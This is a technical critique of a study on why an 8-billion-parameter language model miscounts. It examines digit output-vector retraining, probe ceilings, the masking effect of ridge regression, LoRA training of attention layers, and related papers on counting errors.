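Doubling all nine digit vectors doesn't change which digit scores highest, so it can't correct a wrong count. To change how the digits rank, Garcia used row retraining, which fits new digit vectors to counting prompts and leaves the rest of the model fixed. Each vector has 4,096 coordinates, so this retrains 36,864 of the model's 8 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy among the nine digits, in percent. The last column shows the accuracy of a linear probe on an early layer, with its estimate of the count rounded to a whole number. Garcia treats this accuracy as an upper bound.

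| Task | Original vectors | Retrained vectors | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting animals | 13.7 | 60.7 | 98.7 |
| Counting characters | 49.3 | 98.0 | 96.8 |
| Addition | 93.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| List length | 57.7 | 99.2 | 100.0 |

The retrained vectors come close to the probe or beat it on three tasks, but on animal counting they fall 38 points short of it. Garcia gives two conflicting explanations for this ceiling. The first is that the digit vectors are so short that spaces and punctuation still outscore them in about 40 percent of prompts. The second is that the ceiling comes from the directions of the digit vectors and has little to do with their length.

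### Competition from spaces and punctuation

If other tokens caused the ceiling, accuracy should rise when they can't win. Garcia's own results show that it doesn't:

| What the retrained vectors had to do | Tokens that could win | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rank the right digit above other digits | Nine digits | 60.7 |
| Beat every token in the vocabulary | All | 60.3 |
| Pick a digit during generation, with other tokens masked | Nine digits | 59.2 |

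In the first and third rows, a space isn't a candidate, so every error is a wrong digit. For the second row, Garcia trained a separate set of vectors to give the right digit a logit 2.0 above the highest logit of any other token. This was enough to overcome nearly all the competing tokens, but accuracy still stopped near 60 percent.

The first explanation also relies on outdated vector lengths. The digit vectors were shorter than average before retraining, but retraining can change their length as well as their direction.

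Competition from non-digit tokens may matter more in other tasks. In character counting, the retrained vectors score 98.0 percent when the choice is limited to digits but only 57.7 percent over the full vocabulary. Part of that drop may come from the training, because Garcia used a different training objective for the second figure. In animal counting, that objective gives 42.7 percent, while the better one gives 60.3 percent.

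Garcia also breaks the results down by count to support the competition account. The rank is the correct digit's position in the whole vocabulary before retraining, and the accuracies are percentages after retraining.

| Count | Rank before | Retrained vectors | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 92.3 | 98.5 |
| 2 | 24 | 100.0 | 96.8 |
| 3 | 32 | 80.3 | 100.0 |
| 4 | 35 | 51.3 | 97.4 |
| 5 | 62 | 39.7 | 100.0 |
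| 6 | 77 | 37.0 | 97.3 |
| 7 | 70 | 30.6 | 100.0 |
| 8 | 81 | 49.2 | 100.0 |
| 9 | 93 | 71.9 | 98.2 |

The accuracies count only digits as candidates, so non-digits that ranked ahead of the correct digit in the original ranking can't have caused the errors. Garcia nevertheless concludes that larger digits face stronger competition from non-digits, based on a comparison of 1, which ranked 9th and reached 92.3 percent, with 7, which ranked 70th and reached 30.6 percent. The digit 9 had the worst rank and still reached 71.9 percent. Across all nine digits, a worse rank does tend to go with lower accuracy (rank correlation 0.62), but both change with the size of the count, and nine data points are too few to separate the effect of rank from that of count size.

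The low accuracy in the middle needs a different explanation, possibly that the model represents larger counts less distinctly. In *Count Me If You Can*, Bai and Mehrotra studied two models of about 30 billion parameters and found that the average internal vectors for neighboring large counts were 3 to 6 times closer together than those for neighboring small counts. This would explain the fall in accuracy from 2 to 7. Accuracy may recover at 9 because a 9 can only be mistaken for something smaller. The way the vectors were fitted could also produce a similar dip, and a table of which wrong digits the model chose would help distinguish the two explanations.

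### Do nine better vectors exist?

The second explanation is correct but incomplete. When only digits compete, the hidden states and the nine digit vectors determine every answer, so with the hidden states fixed, errors must come from the vectors. But this doesn't explain why training failed to find better vectors. There may be no better set, the training data may have been too limited, or the fitting method may have been poor.

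An appendix result counts against the first possibility. Garcia's classifier that read every test count correctly from the final layer is a logistic regression. For each digit $k$ it computes a score

$$s_k = v_k \cdot h + c_k$$

and picks the highest. This is the same calculation as the output layer's restricted argmax, with nine new vectors $v_k$ and nine biases $c_k$.

Hidden states from similar prompts usually share a component that can act as a bias, so the biases probably don't explain the difference. There is therefore very likely a set of nine output vectors that gives the correct answer for nearly all of those prompts.

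Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026), in *RepProbe*, make the same argument about models that process video. They asked models how many times an action repeats, and trained a linear classifier on the final-layer state with 1,000 labeled clips. They point out that the classifier has no more capacity than the model's own output layer, because both are linear. On artificial clips, the classifier for Qwen3-VL-8B came within one of the true count 92.5 percent of the time, compared with 17.5 percent for the model's own answers. On real exercise videos, the figures were 44.7 and 24.2 percent, so a linear readout doesn't always do well.

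Garcia's 100 percent isn't directly comparable with the 60.7 percent, because the appendix doesn't describe the prompts or the amount of training data. The prompts don't look much easier for the unedited model, which picked the right digit only 10 percent of the time. Pointing each digit vector at the average hidden state for its count raised this to 43.3 percent. The gap between 43.3 and 100 percent on these prompts therefore came from how the nine vectors were chosen.

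### The fitting method

Garcia's summary for general readers describes 300 training steps, but the comparison of fitting methods treats ridge regression as the original method. Regression can be a poor way to train a classifier. It usually sets a target of 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, then minimizes the squared errors. The notes *4.2 Linear Regression of an Indicator Matrix* explain that this can miss a middle class completely, an effect called masking, even when straight boundaries separate all the classes.

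Suppose a count of $n$ produces the hidden state $(1, n)$. The digit vectors $(-k^2/2,\ k)$ give digit $k$ the logit $nk - k^2/2$, which is highest at $k = n$, so all nine counts come out right. With the same number of examples of each count, least squares gives digit $k$ a different score:

$$\frac{1}{9} + \frac{(k-5)(n-5)}{60}$$

The highest score goes to "1" for every count below 5 and to "9" for every count above 5. At 5, all nine digits tie. Both readouts use nine vectors with two coordinates each, but the second is reliably right only for counts of 1 and 9.

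Real hidden states have thousands of coordinates, so masking should be much milder in them. Still, masking favors the ends of the range over the middle, and accuracy is also higher for counts near the ends. If masking is responsible, many of the wrong answers for middle counts should be digits near the ends of the range. If the model merely represents large counts less distinctly, the wrong answers should mostly be digits adjacent to the right one.

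Garcia tested the fitting method by training the same nine vectors with Adam for 600 steps. Accuracy rose to 67.5 percent, from 56.7 percent with ridge regression in the same experiment, so the fitting method accounts for part of the shortfall. Garcia attributes the remaining 31 points, up to the probe's 98.5 percent, to a ceiling in the task, but testing one alternative method with one set of training settings isn't enough to establish that.

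In a second test, Garcia trained 59 output vectors instead of nine, adding the 50 best aligned with the count direction. Accuracy stayed at exactly 67.5 percent. We'd expect about that result whatever caused the ceiling, because the extra vectors belong to other tokens, whose logits don't enter a comparison among digits. The extra vectors could have affected accuracy only by changing how the digit vectors developed during training. We can therefore learn little from this result about whether the readout had enough capacity.

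Retraining can make a good readout worse. On addition, the original digit vectors gave 88.7 percent accuracy over the full vocabulary, and the retrained ones gave 56.0 percent. Retraining could have produced the original vectors, so it doesn't always find the best ones available.

### The training data

Garcia also suggests that hidden states vary too much between prompts with the same answer. In the animal-counting task, 84 percent of the variance in the last layer is between prompts with the same count, compared with 56 percent in the list-length task. The animal-counting passages differ in their animals, distractors and wording, while the lists all follow one template.

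This kind of variance doesn't by itself limit a linear readout, which can ignore directions that carry no information about the count. Suppose the first coordinate of a state is −1 for one count and 1 for another, and the second coordinate is noise with a variance of 5.25. Then 84 percent of the variance is within counts, but the first coordinate still separates the two counts perfectly. The extra variance does make the readout harder to learn, because training requires enough examples to reveal which directions to ignore.

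The retraining used 600 to 800 examples, and each hidden state has 4,096 coordinates. With so many more coordinates than examples, some set of nine vectors almost certainly classifies every training prompt correctly, whether or not it works on new ones. Training accuracy would therefore help explain the 60 percent result, but Garcia doesn't report it for the main experiment. If it was near 100 percent, the vectors fitted the training prompts but didn't generalize, and more varied examples should help. If it was near 60 percent, the fit stopped too early or the penalty on large weights was too strong.

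Results with other prompts show that nine vectors can do much better. These are accuracies among digits, in percent:

| Prompts for Qwen3-8B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Animal counting, main evaluation | 13.7 | 60.7 |
| Animal counting, earlier set of prompts | 11.3 | 93.8 |
| Counting questions in chat format | 20.4 | 99.9 |
| Natural-language questions about new kinds of objects | 12.3 | 65.2 |

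Accuracy was 97.5 percent on the training prompts and 93.8 percent on prompts held out from training. The last row is a harder test of generalization, because Garcia trained the vectors on five kinds of objects and tested them on three others. Training on 15 kinds raised accuracy only to 67.7 percent. Garcia calls this ceiling structural, but it limits how well the vectors transfer to unfamiliar objects, not how well they handle new questions about familiar ones.

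The chat-format result is the most informative because the output layer's capacity stayed the same. Chat formatting changed the hidden states, and nine retrained vectors then gave almost perfect accuracy. This result and the logistic regression make a fixed limit near 60 percent very unlikely. The prompts, the training data and the fitting method probably all contribute to the lower accuracy, but the published results don't show how much each one contributes.

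### The probe reads a different layer

The 38-point gap is also a poor measure of the accuracy that better digit vectors could add. The 98.7 percent probe reads an early layer, while the output layer can only use the last one. If the count becomes less precise between the early layer and the last, better digit vectors could not close the whole gap.

Rounding a probe's estimate is itself a linear readout with nine rows. If the estimate is $\hat{c}$, the nearest whole number is the $k$ with the highest value of

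$$k\,\hat{c} - \frac{k^2}{2}$$

So if the probe worked on the last layer, it could serve as nine digit vectors with biases. In Garcia's measurements for a later experiment, a regression on the last layer explained 97.4 percent of the variance in the count. For counts spread evenly from 1 to 9, that leaves a typical error of 0.42. If the errors are normally distributed, rounding gives the right count only about 80 percent of the time.

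That estimate suggests that part of the gap comes from comparing layers. It isn't a limit on all linear readouts, since a classifier can do better than a rounded regression. In chat format, where the retrained vectors reached 99.9 percent, the regression explained at least 99.96 percent of the variance at every layer.

### Why generation fell to zero

The vectors that scored around 60 percent among digits scored 0 percent in ordinary greedy generation. Garcia's explanation is that each generation step has a new hidden state, so a correction to the output layer can't carry over unless earlier layers also strengthen the count.

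The study's own figures suggest a simpler cause. In the run of 2,000 prompts, the unedited model almost always wrote a digit within eight tokens, while the model with retrained vectors never did. Qwen3-8B doesn't use its output vectors as inputs, so retraining them can't affect a hidden state until the two versions write different tokens. Because only the digits' logits changed, that first happens when one version picks a digit and the other doesn't. So when the unedited model wrote its first digit, the retrained model had the same hidden state but picked a token that wasn't a digit.

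Retraining must have lowered the digits' logits relative to those of other tokens at that position, which a restricted score can't detect. Ridge regression could easily cause this drop. With targets of 1 and 0, it gives the right digit a logit of about 1, which beats the eight other digits, with logits near 0, but is probably far below the logit of a space or a word.

The vectors trained against the whole vocabulary put the right digit first in 60.3 percent of prompts. In greedy generation, the model would therefore begin its answer with the right digit about that often, without any change to its earlier layers. The zero result applies to one way of training the digit vectors and doesn't show that changes to the output layer can't work in generation.

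### Training the earlier layers

Accuracy no longer stopped near 60 percent when Garcia trained other parts of the model and left the output vectors unchanged. Garcia used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small trainable correction to a weight matrix, on the query and value matrices in the attention layers. The query matrices help determine which earlier positions a token draws on, and the value matrices help determine what information it takes from them.

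After 200 training steps, the model ranked the right digit first in the full vocabulary for 91.7 percent of animal-counting prompts. In greedy generation, it answered 83.1 percent of prompts correctly on a mixture of animal counting, character counting and addition, and about 95 to 97 percent on animal counting alone. The digit vectors kept their original lengths and directions throughout, so the model can produce hidden states for which those vectors give the right digit more than 90 percent of the time, even when spaces and newlines are also candidates.

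Some of this gain may come from learning the answer format, since the training rewarded an immediate digit. But the model must also have become better at choosing between digits, with accuracy among digits rising from about 14 percent to at least 91.7 percent. After training, a regression on the last layer explained 99.8 percent of the variance in the count, up from 97.4 percent. By the same calculation, rounding errors are very rare at that level.

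The comparison with row retraining is uneven because the attention corrections contain 7.67 million trainable numbers, about 200 times as many as the vectors for the nine digits. The result shows that changing earlier layers is sufficient, but it doesn't rule out that changing the output layer could also be sufficient.

Garcia then tried to show that the query and value matrices were the right place to intervene, but the experiment "showed the opposite", according to the summary. These results are for animal counting with a single random seed. The rank is the correct digit's position in the logit lens's ranking of the vocabulary.

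| Matrices trained | Generation accuracy (%) | Rank of correct digit |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 67.0 | 14 |
| Key | 49.5 | 1 |
| Value | 68.0 | 229 |
| Attention output | 87.0 | 22 |
| Query and value | 63.5 | 9 |
| Feed-forward | 96.0 | 3,384 |

Garcia argues that the ranks still support the original idea, because training the query and value matrices makes the digit readable by the output layer, while training the feed-forward layers adds general capacity. The table doesn't support this well, since the key matrices had the best rank but the lowest accuracy. A rank of 3,384, like some of the study's other logit-lens ranks, is also hard to reconcile with a model that writes the correct digit 96 percent of the time.

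These runs also seem to have changed much less of the model. Garcia reports 0.13 million trainable numbers for the query-only run, which matches a rank-16 correction to a single layer ($16 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096) = 131{,}072$). The 7.67 million in the main experiment match corrections to all 36 layers. This difference may be why training the query and value matrices gave only 63.5 percent here. The feed-forward result is impressive, but one seed isn't enough to show which kind of layer is the best target.

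### Errors that arise before the output layer

Training the earlier layers worked, but that doesn't prove they caused the original errors. Two other studies looked for the cause more directly, in simpler counting tasks.

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* traced Llama-3.2-1B's answer through its layers on a prompt that contained one word ten times. The logit lens ranked 12 highest among the numbers just before the feed-forward block in layer 14, and 8 highest just after it. The model's final answer was also 8. Removing the block's contribution changed that answer, so the block helped cause this error. But 12 was also wrong, so the paper overstates this model's logit lens results when it describes a correct count being overwritten.

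In the same experiments, a probe's score was a poor guide to the model's output. At the last layer, a probe explained 86 and 84 percent of the variance in the two models that counted correctly, and 93 percent in Llama-3.2-3B, which got the count wrong. Each probe used only 13 prompts, so the exact values are uncertain.

In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, three models with about 30 billion parameters often gave the wrong length for a list when asked directly. When the prompt made them enumerate the items first, they were right 97 to 100 percent of the time. Their output vectors were the same in both cases, so the improvement must come from the different hidden states. An attempt to fix the errors by reversing and halving the output of one late feed-forward block in Qwen2.5-32B corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct ones wrong.

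### Where retraining the output vectors doesn't help

Garcia ran the same kind of retraining on two tests where a readout problem seemed unlikely. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the unedited model scored 70.2 percent. Even with 3,000 training examples, retraining the output vectors for the answer letters lowered this to 55.6 percent, so training had again found worse vectors than the originals. A probe for the answer had cosines of 0.31 to 0.48 with the letters' output vectors, compared with at most 0.032 for counts and digits. The model's answer therefore already seems to be in a form the output layer can use.

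GSM8K consists of school math problems that take several steps to solve. On those with single-digit answers, retraining the digit vectors raised accuracy from 9.6 to 12.8 percent, and a rounded probe reached 15.8 percent. At the end of the question, the probe explained almost none of the variance in the answer. The model has probably not computed the answer by then, in which case there is no answer for new output vectors to decode. On DROP, a reading test whose questions often require counting or arithmetic, the probe explained about 21 percent of the variance, and retraining raised accuracy from 20 to 28 percent.
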